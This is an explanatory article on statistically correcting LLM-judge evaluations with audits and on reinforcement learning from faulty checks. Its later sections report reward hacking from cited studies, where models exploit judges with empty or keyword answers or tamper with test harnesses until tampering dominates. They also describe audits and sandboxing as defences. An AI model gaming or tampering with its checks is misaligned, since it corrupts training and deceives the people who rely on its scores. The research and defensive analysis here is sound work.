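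Even when an automated judge agrees closely with people, statistical tests on its scores can report differences that don't exist. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between equally good systems, where a sound test should report a difference only 5 percent of the time. On rating scales, tests on raw judge scores reported false differences most often when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. Higher agreement helped with right-or-wrong verdicts, but even with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, about 37 percent of tests could report false differences. A plausible reason is that a precise judge with a steady bias makes a small false difference look certain.

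### Two ways to correct the result

Error-rate inversion calculates what accuracy would have produced the judge's result. Let θ be the share of outputs that are right, *s* the judge's sensitivity, *f* its false-positive rate and *a* the share it accepts. The judge accepts right outputs at the rate *s* and wrong ones at the rate *f*, so

*a* = *s* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

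In the example, the formula gives (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80, which is the true accuracy. The same formula can correct for an auditor's known error rates, as described earlier. Here the judge's error rates come from the audited sample, where *s* is the share of right outputs that the judge accepts and *f* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the audited sample instead. A random sample may happen to contain more or fewer right outputs than the whole set, and the judge's verdicts give a hint of which. The estimate is

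share right in the sample + *w* × (share accepted in the whole set − share accepted in the sample).

The weight *w* determines how much the estimate relies on the hint, and the simplest version sets it to 1. Because the sample is random, the judge's two shares are equal on average. The adjustment therefore averages zero for any fixed weight, and the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is.

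Suppose the company audits 200 random outputs and finds that 156 (78 percent) are right. The judge accepts 148 of those 156 and 12 of the 44 wrong ones. It therefore accepts 160 outputs, or 80 percent of the sample, compared with 82 percent of the whole set. Prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 adds this 2-point difference to the audited 78 percent and gives 80 percent. Inversion uses the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs in the sample, 148/156 = 94.9 percent and 12/44 = 27.3 percent, and gives (0.82 − 0.273) / (0.949 − 0.273), or 81 percent.

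### Why the two methods need different numbers of audits

When the audits are a random sample of the set, the two methods differ only in the weight they give the 2-point difference. Inversion also starts from the audited 78 percent and adds the difference, with a weight of 1/(*s* − *f*). With the sample's error rates, the weight is 1/0.676 = 1.48, and 78 + 1.48 × 2 gives the same 81 percent.

The best weight depends on how much more often accepted outputs are right than rejected ones. In the whole set, 7,600 of the 8,200 accepted outputs are right (92.7 percent), compared with 400 of the 1,800 rejected ones (22.2 percent), a difference of about 70 percentage points. One extra point of accepted outputs should therefore mean 0.70 extra points of right ones, so the best weight is 0.70, which gives an estimate of 79.4 percent.

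With the judge's true error rates, inversion uses a weight of 1/0.65 = 1.54, which is too large. Inversion treats the entire difference between the sample and the whole set as a difference in accuracy, but some of it is chance, because the judge may make more mistakes of one kind in the sample than in the rest of the set. Inversion magnifies that chance difference along with the real one.

The number of audits needed for a standard error *t*, if the judge can examine any number of outputs, is

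[θ(1 − θ) − 2*w* × θ(1 − θ)(*s* − *f*) + *w*² × *a*(1 − *a*)] / *t*².

In the example, for a standard error of 2 points, or a 95 percent margin of about 4 points, this becomes (0.16 − 0.208*w* + 0.1476*w*²) / 0.0004.

| Method | Weight | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct auditing, no judge | 0 | 400 |
| Error-rate inversion | 1.54 | 473 |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | 1 | 249 |
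| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.70 | 217 |

Inversion needs about 419 audits if the auditor chooses the mix of right and wrong outputs that measures the judge's error rates most efficiently, which here is about 274 right and 145 wrong. But the auditor can't tell which outputs are wrong before auditing them, and finding 145 wrong ones at random would take more than 700 audits. The figure of 419 is realistic only if the auditor already has enough suitable outputs with known verdicts. Even then, inversion needs more audits than an estimate that ignores the judge.

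The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the auditor's, ρ², summarizes how useful the judge is. In the example, it is 0.46. With the best weight, prediction-powered inference multiplies the number of audits needed by 1 − ρ², so this judge reduces that number by 46 percent. Inversion from a random sample multiplies the number by (1 − ρ²)/ρ², which reduces it only if ρ² is above one half. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, even unweighted prediction-powered inference is more precise than inversion.

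The judge can examine only a limited number of outputs, and a planning formula in Kim (2026), *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, accounts for this. By that formula, the example requires 265 audits if the judge examines 1,000 outputs, 221 if it examines 10,000, and at least 217 however many it examines. At $86 per audit, the drop from 400 to 221 saves about $15,400, so using the judge on 10,000 outputs is worthwhile if it costs less than $1.54 per output.

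### Why accurate judges often save nothing under inversion

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues tested inversion with eight models that judged each other's answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model on each benchmark. Inversion needed fewer audits than direct auditing for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. Both results assume unlimited judging and the ideal mix of right and wrong outputs, so inversion would do worse in a real audit.

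The judges were fairly accurate, but their accuracy was a poor guide to how many audits they would save. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84 percent of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it with inversion would take four times as many audits as direct auditing. GPT-5.5 answers about 80 percent of these questions correctly, so a judge can be right most of the time by accepting nearly everything. Inversion requires a large gap between *s* and *f*. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, where 89 percent of the verdicts were right and inversion took about 31 percent fewer audits than direct auditing.

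The cost of judging reduces the benefit further. On MMLU-Pro, using the judge saves money only if an audit costs more than about 9 cents for the best of the six pairs, or more than $21.55 for the worst.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern. By their formula, a judge that correctly classifies 90 percent of right outputs and 90 percent of wrong ones saves audits under inversion only if the evaluated model's accuracy is between 17 and 83 percent. A judge that correctly classifies less than about 85 percent of each kind never saves audits. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, was accurate enough to save audits, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini did save audits on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

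Prediction-powered inference can still be used with a poor judge, because it can give that judge's verdicts a low weight. If the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, the best weight is zero and the method becomes direct auditing. Inversion has no such safeguard, because its formula divides by *s* − *f*, which is close to zero for such a judge.

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4 percent of the right answers and 40.2 percent of the wrong ones, and 70 percent of its verdicts were right. Those figures imply that about 41 percent of the answers were right and that ρ² was about 0.20. For a model with that share of right answers, inversion would require about four times as many audits as direct auditing, while prediction-powered inference with the best weight would require about a fifth fewer than direct auditing.

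*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested prediction-powered inference on machine translation, using human ratings as the ground truth. The 95 percent intervals based only on an LLM's scores contained the true difference between two translation systems about 30 percent of the time. Prediction-powered intervals based on the same scores contained it close to 95 percent of the time, and were narrower than intervals based on human ratings alone.

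### The factor-of-two limit

Companies most want help evaluating their newest models, which are often better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs are, then ρ² is at most one half. They also prove that no unbiased method using only right-or-wrong verdicts and a random sample of audits can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Together, these results mean that such a judge can't cut the number of audits by more than half, no matter how many outputs it examines.

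Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right. The auditor is in effect trying to count the 100 errors. A judge that is no more accurate than the model will make at least as many mistakes in grading those outputs as there are errors to count.

The number of audits a judge saves also depends on which mistakes it makes. Out of 1,000 outputs, one judge might reject all 100 wrong ones and also 100 right ones. It is right 90 percent of the time, and its ρ² of 0.44 means it saves 44 percent of the audits. Another judge might accept all 1,000 outputs. It is also right 90 percent of the time, but it saves no audits. Dorner and colleagues show that the correlation can be zero at any level of agreement short of perfect.

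The limit also means that inversion from a random sample can never reduce the number of audits needed with such a judge, because that would require a ρ² above one half.

A judge that is more accurate than the model can reduce the number of audits further. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the number of audits can fall by a factor of at most 2/ε. In the worked example, the judge misjudges 10 percent of outputs and the model gets 20 percent wrong, so ε is 0.5 and the limit is a factor of 4. The actual factor is only 400/217, or about 1.8.

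Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings for real judges. On MMLU, the leading models of 2024 could save more than half of the audits only when they judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and the possible saving was often much smaller. On MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions, GPT-4 could save close to half of the audits for some of the chatbots it judged. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, even the strongest judge couldn't save half when it evaluated the weakest model. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so the limit still applies to a better judge if the evaluated model has improved just as much.

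### Ways around the limit

The most promising way to save more audits is to choose tasks where judging is easier than answering, or to make judging easier. In the earlier citation study, judges had a balanced accuracy of about 58 percent without the source and 79 percent with it. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1. On those claims, a judge without the source could therefore save at most about 16 percent of the audits, while one with the source might save up to 58 percent.

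A judge can also give the probability that an answer is right instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B do this for MMLU answers. This increased the savings to slightly above half for the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B, but they stayed below half for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. A version of the factor-of-two limit also applies to such probabilities when they are used in prediction-powered inference.

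Stratified sampling helps when the judge is much better on some kinds of output than on others, because the auditor can check more of the outputs where the judge is weaker. Kim gives an example with 500 outputs where ρ² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3. Auditing 33 outputs in the first group and 61 in the second gives a result as precise as 200 direct audits. But most of that saving comes from the judge. Across Kim's examples, dividing the audits this way saved at most 12.9 percent compared with auditing the same share of each group. When Dorner and colleagues treated the 57 subjects in MMLU as separate groups, a judge could save more than half the audits in at most 6 of them.

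The limit applies only to unbiased methods, so it doesn't cover methods that accept a little bias. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the model's accuracy and the judge's error rates together, but allow only error rates that are plausible given the audits. This adds some bias but reduces the effect of chance. The average squared error was up to about 9 percent lower than with other methods that don't divide the outputs into groups. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence had an error up to 30 percent lower than the best alternative, about the same reduction as 43 percent more audits would give. The gains were largest when there were few audits.

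### When the audits come from another set

Inversion has the advantage that the audits don't have to come from the set under evaluation. Suppose the company audited an older model that was right 60 percent of the time, and the judge accepted 69 percent of its outputs. The judge now accepts 82 percent of a new model's outputs, none of which have been audited. If the judge still accepts 95 percent of correct outputs and 30 percent of incorrect ones, inversion gives the correct accuracy of 80 percent. Unweighted prediction-powered inference adds the 13-point rise in acceptance to the old 60 percent and gives 73 percent.

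Lee and colleagues show that inversion stays unbiased in this situation if the judge's error rates haven't changed. They consider this plausible when the judge and its instructions stay the same, but note that a judge's verdicts may depend on things like the length or style of a response. A stronger model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot. If the judge accepts 50 percent of the new model's wrong outputs instead of 30 percent, it accepts 86 percent of all outputs, and inversion with the old rates also gives 86 percent. A fresh random audit of the new model would make it unnecessary to assume that the error rates are unchanged.

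### Running a combined audit

In guidelines for prediction-powered inference, Arawjo recommends that the developer tune the judge on data separate from the audited outputs. Otherwise the judge may fit those outputs unusually well, and the audit will underestimate the judge's mistakes. The auditor should then choose the sample at random and, when comparing two models on the same questions, check both models' answers to each sampled question.

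Arawjo recommends at least 30 audits for each system and advises against using the method with fewer than 15. The auditor has to estimate the best weight from the audits, and a small sample can give a poor weight and an interval that is too narrow.

Complete agreement in a small sample is also misleading. If the judge and the auditor agree on all 30 outputs, the method treats the judge as perfect, with no uncertainty about its error rate. But by the rule of three, 30 agreements show only that the error rate is probably below 10 percent. Arawjo suggests adding two invented judge errors to the sample, one wrong acceptance and one wrong rejection.

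The audits also show whether the judge helped. In Arawjo's simulations, when ρ² was 0.4, adding the judge's scores made the estimate about as precise as one from one and a half times as many audits. When ρ² was below 0.2, the judge added little or no precision. If ρ² is that low, the company should report the audited average alone, or improve the judge on other data and start again.

### Particular outputs and outputs chosen for their scores

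A corrected average doesn't change any individual verdict. In the worked example, the company learns that about 8,000 of the 10,000 outputs are right, but the judge still wrongly accepts 600 and wrongly rejects 400, and the correction doesn't identify which ones. Any one accepted output still has a 7 percent chance of being wrong.

The average is even less informative about outputs that someone has chosen for their high scores. If a model writes 100 answers and a judge picks the one it scores highest, the judge's errors influence the choice. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) study this problem for models that predict the results of expensive experiments. Researchers use such a model to screen many candidate materials or designs, then rely on the one with the best predicted result.

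Suppose the model seriously overrates 1 percent of candidates. In the worst case, it ranks an overrated candidate first whenever the pool contains one. With 100 candidates per pool, the top-ranked candidate is then overrated 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent of the time. A random audit of all candidates would correctly show an error rate of 1 percent but would not reveal the much higher rate among top-ranked candidates.

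Random audits can rule out the worst case only with a very large sample. To guarantee that at most 1 percent of the favorites are overrated, the auditor would have to show that at most about 0.01 percent of all candidates are overrated. By the rule of three, that takes around 30,000 audits without a failure. Ma and Zhao instead recommend auditing the favorites directly. The auditor repeatedly draws a new pool, lets the model choose, and tests only the chosen candidate. About 300 rounds without a failure are enough for the same guarantee.

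They tested this on three tasks where they knew the true quality of every candidate. Two involved choosing settings for machine-learning programs, and the third involved choosing among 15,625 neural network designs. On one task, they trained two simple predictors the same way. In random audits, the first overrated 24.7 percent of candidates and the second 25.2 percent. But when they used each predictor to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, the first predictor's pick was never overrated and the second's always was, because only the second's errors were among the candidates it ranked highest.

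A random audit can also make a predictor look worse than it is. Some predictors overrated up to a third of random candidates but, in large pools, almost never overrated the candidates they scored highest. R², the usual measure of a predictor's accuracy, was also a weak guide. On the neural network task, when the predictors had trained only on poor designs, R² had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual quality of their choices. An audit that tested the predictors' choices over 120 rounds had a correlation of 0.80.

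The same procedure works for an LLM judge that picks answers. The auditor draws prompts at random, has the model write as many answers to each as it does in normal use, and checks the one the judge picks. The result applies only to that judge, model and number of answers, because the chance of a bad pick can change with how many answers the judge has to choose from. Ma and Zhao recommend a new audit whenever someone retrains the predictor or the mix of candidates changes.

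Even an audit of the judge's choices gives only an average over many of them. Ma and Zhao therefore use predictions to choose what to test next, but accept a conclusion about a candidate only after actually evaluating it. To find 100 neural network designs in the top 1 percent, they used a predictor to pick one design from each pool of 100, then tested each pick. Including the evaluations used to train and audit the predictor, this took one fourteenth as many evaluations as testing designs at random. A company can likewise audit each answer a judge prefers before relying on it.

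## Training a model on the verdicts of a check

Training on a judge's verdicts repeats selection thousands of times and changes the model after each round, whereas using the judge to pick the best of 100 answers selects only once. An error in the judge that barely affects a benchmark score can therefore come to dominate what the trained model writes.

### One training step

Most training of this kind uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a check gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then calculates

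advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and the check accepts two. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. If the check accepts all eight or none, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. It also can't learn a solution that it never writes.

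Nothing in the formula refers to the truth. Gupta and Joshi point out that the method amplifies whatever the check accepts, including false positives.

### Random errors weaken the signal

A check's errors are random if they depend only on whether the answer is right, as if the check sometimes flipped a coin instead of looking. Such a check accepts a right answer with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, where FNR and FPR are its false-negative and false-positive rates. On average, right answers therefore earn more than wrong ones by

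J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

If a check has a false-positive rate of 20 percent and a false-negative rate of 10 percent, right answers get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so J, the difference, is 0.7. If half of the answers are right, the overall average is 0.55, with right answers 0.35 above it and wrong ones 0.35 below. With a perfect check, both gaps would be 0.5. The training signal still favors right answers but is only 0.7 times as strong. Dividing by the standard deviation changes its size a little more, but not its direction.

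Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze how J affects a whole training run. In their idealized model, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect check, and noise only slows training. If J is zero, the trained model drifts without improving, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python exercises while randomly corrupting the test verdicts. Before training, it solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems.

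| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Many developers also penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point, and with such a penalty the theory predicts that noise lowers accuracy permanently.

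In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, possibly because the model was usually wrong. When the check made only false negatives, every answer it rewarded was right, but when it made only false positives, about 17 percent of the rewarded answers were right at the start.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested much heavier noise in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random 40 percent of them, so that wrong answers to those problems earned 1 and right answers earned 0. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for a model trained on correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards for half of the problems, which makes J zero, training failed.

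Other models were less tolerant of errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the questions were reversed, even though J was 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. J predicts the direction of learning fairly well, but not how much accuracy a given model will lose.

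Wrong answer keys do more lasting damage when they contain mistakes the model tends to make. When Zhu and Kang trained on such keys, the average score across five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10 percent of the answers wrong, and by 9.8 points with all of them supposedly wrong. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), from the AI group at the investment firm Bridgewater, also disputes recent claims that training tolerates large amounts of bad data, including one that "100% incorrect" answers reduce performance by only 5 percent. Labels described as entirely wrong may include some correct ones, as Zhu and Kang's did.

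### Errors that a model can learn to produce

A model can't exploit a check's random errors, because nothing it writes makes them more likely. But if a check wrongly accepts every answer containing a certain word, the model can learn to write that word.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained two open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the correct answer, and built one error at a time into the check. The table shows how often the trained models were right on new sums.

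| Error in the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models were right 20.6 and 16.2 percent of the time, so training on the last check's verdicts made both far less accurate.

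The two words had different effects because each led the model to answer in a different way. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of its answer and then usually did the sum correctly. Once almost every answer contained the word, the check accepted almost everything, the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped early. A model rewarded for "python" began to write Python code and then made up the output, because it had no way to run the code. The check rewarded these invented numbers as much as correct ones, and the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

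To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues measured how often the untrained model used a phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Answers containing either "reason step by" or "let me verify" were somewhat worse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent of answers, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2 percent because the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9 percent, and the model learned to do the sums correctly before the phrase could spread, reaching 89 percent accuracy. When the rewarded phrases were associated with better answers, accuracy levelled off around 70 percent.

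A check's error rate before training is a poor guide to how well training on its verdicts will go. One test halved the range of accepted near misses by accepting only those on one side of the right answer. The new check made fewer errors at the start, but training ended with a worse result, probably because the check pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

False negatives that followed a pattern did much less harm, because the model could learn to avoid them. When a check rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both models then improved at the sums, though later than usual.

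Decimal arithmetic is a narrow task, and the researchers planted the errors themselves, but the patterns recurred when they repeated the runs with different random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model. Whether a false positive is exploitable depends on the model as well as the check. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned normally from the check that had ruined the other two models.

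### What happened with ordinary checks

LLM judges can make exploitable errors that nobody planted. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a judge built on Qwen2.5-72B compared answers with a reference solution and rewarded those it marked correct. During one training run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text) and introduced a solution without giving one. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94 percent of the outputs ended up as the same two-word phrase.

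Zhao and colleagues then measured how often judges accepted content-free answers. The average was 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B, 66.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 6 percent for o1. Newer judges may do better, but a low average offers limited protection if the model in training finds a content-free answer that the judge accepts. In experiments by Li and colleagues with another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, and 88 percent of the false positives were empty outputs.

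Making a judge more accurate doesn't necessarily make it safer to train with. In their study of maths checkers, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge model to recognize right answers that rule-based software had rejected. The share it recognized rose from 49 to 62 percent, and the answers it accepted were also slightly more likely to be right. These gains were on ordinary answers, however, and a model trained with the fine-tuned judge learned to exploit it by producing unusual ones. That model's best score on a group of maths benchmarks was 55.6 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for a model trained with the original judge.

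Leaky tests, by contrast, did little harm in an experiment by Zhang, who trained small models on 250 Python exercises. One group of copies was rewarded for passing the original tests and another for passing a much larger set of extra tests. With the main model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems, the copies trained on them scored only 0.20 points worse, with an uncertainty range from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse.

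These false positives didn't share a single trick that a model could learn. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were different from one another. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and about 15 percent of rewarded programs were false positives throughout training. This result is reassuring only for this setting. Training lasted 400 steps and raised scores on new problems by less than 3 points, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to spoil. A more capable model trained for longer might find a shortcut that works on many tasks.

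The worst checks are those that a model can change. Some coding tasks give the model access to the test harness, the program that runs the tests and reports the results. Wu and Tang trained a small model, Phi-4-mini, in such a setting. Its first attempts to tamper with the harness failed, and it tampered less often. Later attempts succeeded, and eventually the model tampered in 99.9 percent of its attempts at the problems and solved only 1.2 percent of them. Tampering succeeded most easily when honest work earned little reward.

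In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also trained six models on another model's solutions before reinforcement learning, and 1.2 percent of those solutions contained tampering. Two of the six began to tamper within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

### Why a rising score may not show that the check taught anything

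When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so the model shouldn't have improved. Lv and colleagues got a similar result by rewarding 40 common phrases, such as "First I need to", whatever the final answer. Their model's accuracy peaked at 70.2 percent, then fell because its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before answering.

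Researchers disagree about why this happens. Gupta and Joshi describe three explanations:

- Shao and colleagues blame clipping, a limit on how much one training step can change the probability of an answer. The limit affects likely and unlikely answers differently, so random pushes don't quite cancel out. They strengthen what the model already tends to do, and this Qwen model often solves maths problems by writing out code, which happens to help.
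- Another group suspects that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8 percent. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
- A third group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and attributes them to the strength of the model. It reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family too.

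The evidence for contamination is strong for this model and benchmark. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Contamination can't easily explain the gains the third group found in other models, so the dispute is unresolved. The dispute affects much of this research, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

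A score can also rise because training makes a model choose its most likely answer more consistently. In the arithmetic experiment, lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, raised the untrained Qwen3-1.7B from 20.6 to 53.3 percent. That was half of the gain from training with a perfect check, which brought the model to 85.6 percent. With 16 attempts at each sum, the untrained model found the right answer at least once 93.8 percent of the time, compared with 91.0 percent for the trained one. Training therefore mostly made Qwen answer correctly more often on sums it could already solve. By contrast, training raised OLMo3-7B's success rate with 16 attempts from 81.0 to 96.2 percent.

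A developer can find out what a check contributed by training one copy of a model on the check's verdicts, another on random rewards and a third on rewards for format alone, then comparing them on problems published after the model's training data ends. If the first copy does no better than the others, the model probably learned nothing from the check. Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing more than one family of models and reporting how often the trained model succeeds in one attempt and in several.

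### Repairing the check

The most direct remedy is to correct the answer key or the tests before training. In the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, rechecking the answers was the only remedy that worked for wrong keys. Adjusting mathematically for error rates failed on keys that contained the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true rates.

A small audit can show where repairs will matter most. Zhang had an untrained model write 16 programs for each exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted well which exercises would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false positives. This would make the training reward more accurate, though in that experiment it would have added little to the model's ability.

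When most of a rule-based check's errors are false negatives, a language model can recheck the rejected answers. The rules still accept the easy cases, so the extra computation is modest. Huang and colleagues added a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do this, which raised average accuracy on maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 percent, though training took 25.7 percent longer. On general science questions, where the rules rejected more right answers, the gain was 3.6 points. Xu and colleagues reported gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each step taking 6 percent longer.

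Replacing a rule with a language model can turn harmless errors into dangerous ones. If a rule rejects 0.50 because the answer key has 1/2, the model in training learns a little less, but if a language model accepts meaningless text, the model in training can exploit that. In Huang and colleagues' tests, judges that wrote out their reasoning were easy to fool. One that only returned a verdict was much harder to fool, and the model in training didn't exploit it.

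Developers can also train the judge on its known weaknesses. Li and colleagues did this and cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42, which prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen on two sets of problems. The training removed the known weaknesses but not the judges' general tendency to have such weaknesses, since a new search found other inputs that the improved judges accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time.

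If a model can alter the harness, developers can run the tests somewhere it can't reach and block its access to the files that determine the result. Gupta and Joshi report that stronger protection of this kind cut exploits by AI agents from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of attempts without reducing the number of tasks they completed. They measured this in evaluations, and nobody has yet measured the effect of the same protection over a training run. The protection also doesn't catch wrong programs that pass tests that haven't been tampered with.

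Wu and Tang reduced the reward for attempts when the model's internal activity resembled a known pattern of taking shortcuts. Tampering fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2 to 12.0 percent. The method requires access to the model's internals and an example of the shortcut.

### Using a trusted check some of the time

A developer who can't run a trusted check on every answer might use it for some training steps and a faulty check that is easier to run for the rest. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their arithmetic models. When the faulty check alone would have caused a plateau, using the trusted check at every tenth step was mostly enough to keep the model improving, though more slowly. With the error that rewarded "python", the same schedule only delayed the collapse, and preventing it took the trusted check at every second step.

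Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded word. They learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so their answers passed both checks. Since every answer now passed the faulty check, the steps that used it produced no advantages, and the models learned only from the steps that used the trusted check.

A trusted check costs almost nothing for sums, but it could be very expensive for other tasks. These runs had 500 steps with 256 answers each, so checking all the answers at every tenth step takes 12,800 audits, and at every second step 64,000. At the $7.50 per claim that fact-checkers earned in the study described earlier, those audits would cost $96,000 or $480,000.

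### When random audits deter

Auditors can check fewer answers if being caught costs the model more than losing the reward. Suppose a trick always passes the cheap check and earns 1, while honest work earns *h* on average. An auditor examines a random share *a* of the answers and replaces the reward for any trick with a penalty of −*F*. The trick then earns

(1 − *a*) × 1 − *a* × *F*

on average. This is less than *h* when

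*F* > (1 − *a* − *h*) / *a*.

If honest work has an expected reward of 0.4 and the audit rate is 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed (1 − 0.1 − 0.4) / 0.1 = 5. At exactly 5, the trick has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, the same as honest work.

The calculation assumes that an audit always detects the trick. If an audit detects it with probability *d*, *a* in the formula becomes *a* × *d*.

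| Audit rate | Penalty must exceed, if audits always catch the trick | The same, if they catch it half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | 119 |
| 5% | 11 | 23 |
| 10% | 5 | 11 |
| 20% | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.4 |

If the auditor can't recognize the trick at all, no penalty is large enough to discourage it. Rerunning the same tests would miss every program that exploits a gap in them, so the audit has to check the answer in a different way.

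Difficult tasks need larger penalties because honest work earns less reward on them. If honest work earns only 0.05, the penalty at a 10 percent audit rate has to exceed 8.5. This fits the finding that models began tampering most readily when honest work was rarely rewarded.

The formula also assumes that audits never punish honest work. If an auditor mistakes 5 percent of honest answers for tricks, the required penalty in the first example rises from 5 to about 5.3. Punishing every wrong answer that the check accepted would be even harsher, because many of those answers are honest mistakes, and the model might learn to avoid hard problems if it can. The audits must also be unpredictable, because a model that can tell which answers will be audited can behave well on those and use the trick on the rest.

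Egashira and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles an audit without a penalty, in which the check accepted only some of the wrong answers containing "python". When it accepted 80 percent of them, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. When it accepted 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting the error. A simple comparison of success rates would have predicted trouble at first even at 50 percent, because honest attempts at the sums initially succeeded only about a fifth of the time. Honest accuracy probably overtook the exploit's success rate before the exploit became common.

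A model in training changes only in response to the rewards it receives, not by weighing the risk of an audit, and the GRPO formula can undo the effect of a large penalty. Suppose one of eight answers passes the check by using a trick, and the check also accepts three of the seven honest answers. Without an audit, the trick's advantage is +1. If an audit replaces its reward with −5, its advantage is −2.56. At a 10 percent audit rate, the trick's average advantage is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2.56 = +0.64, so training still reinforces it.

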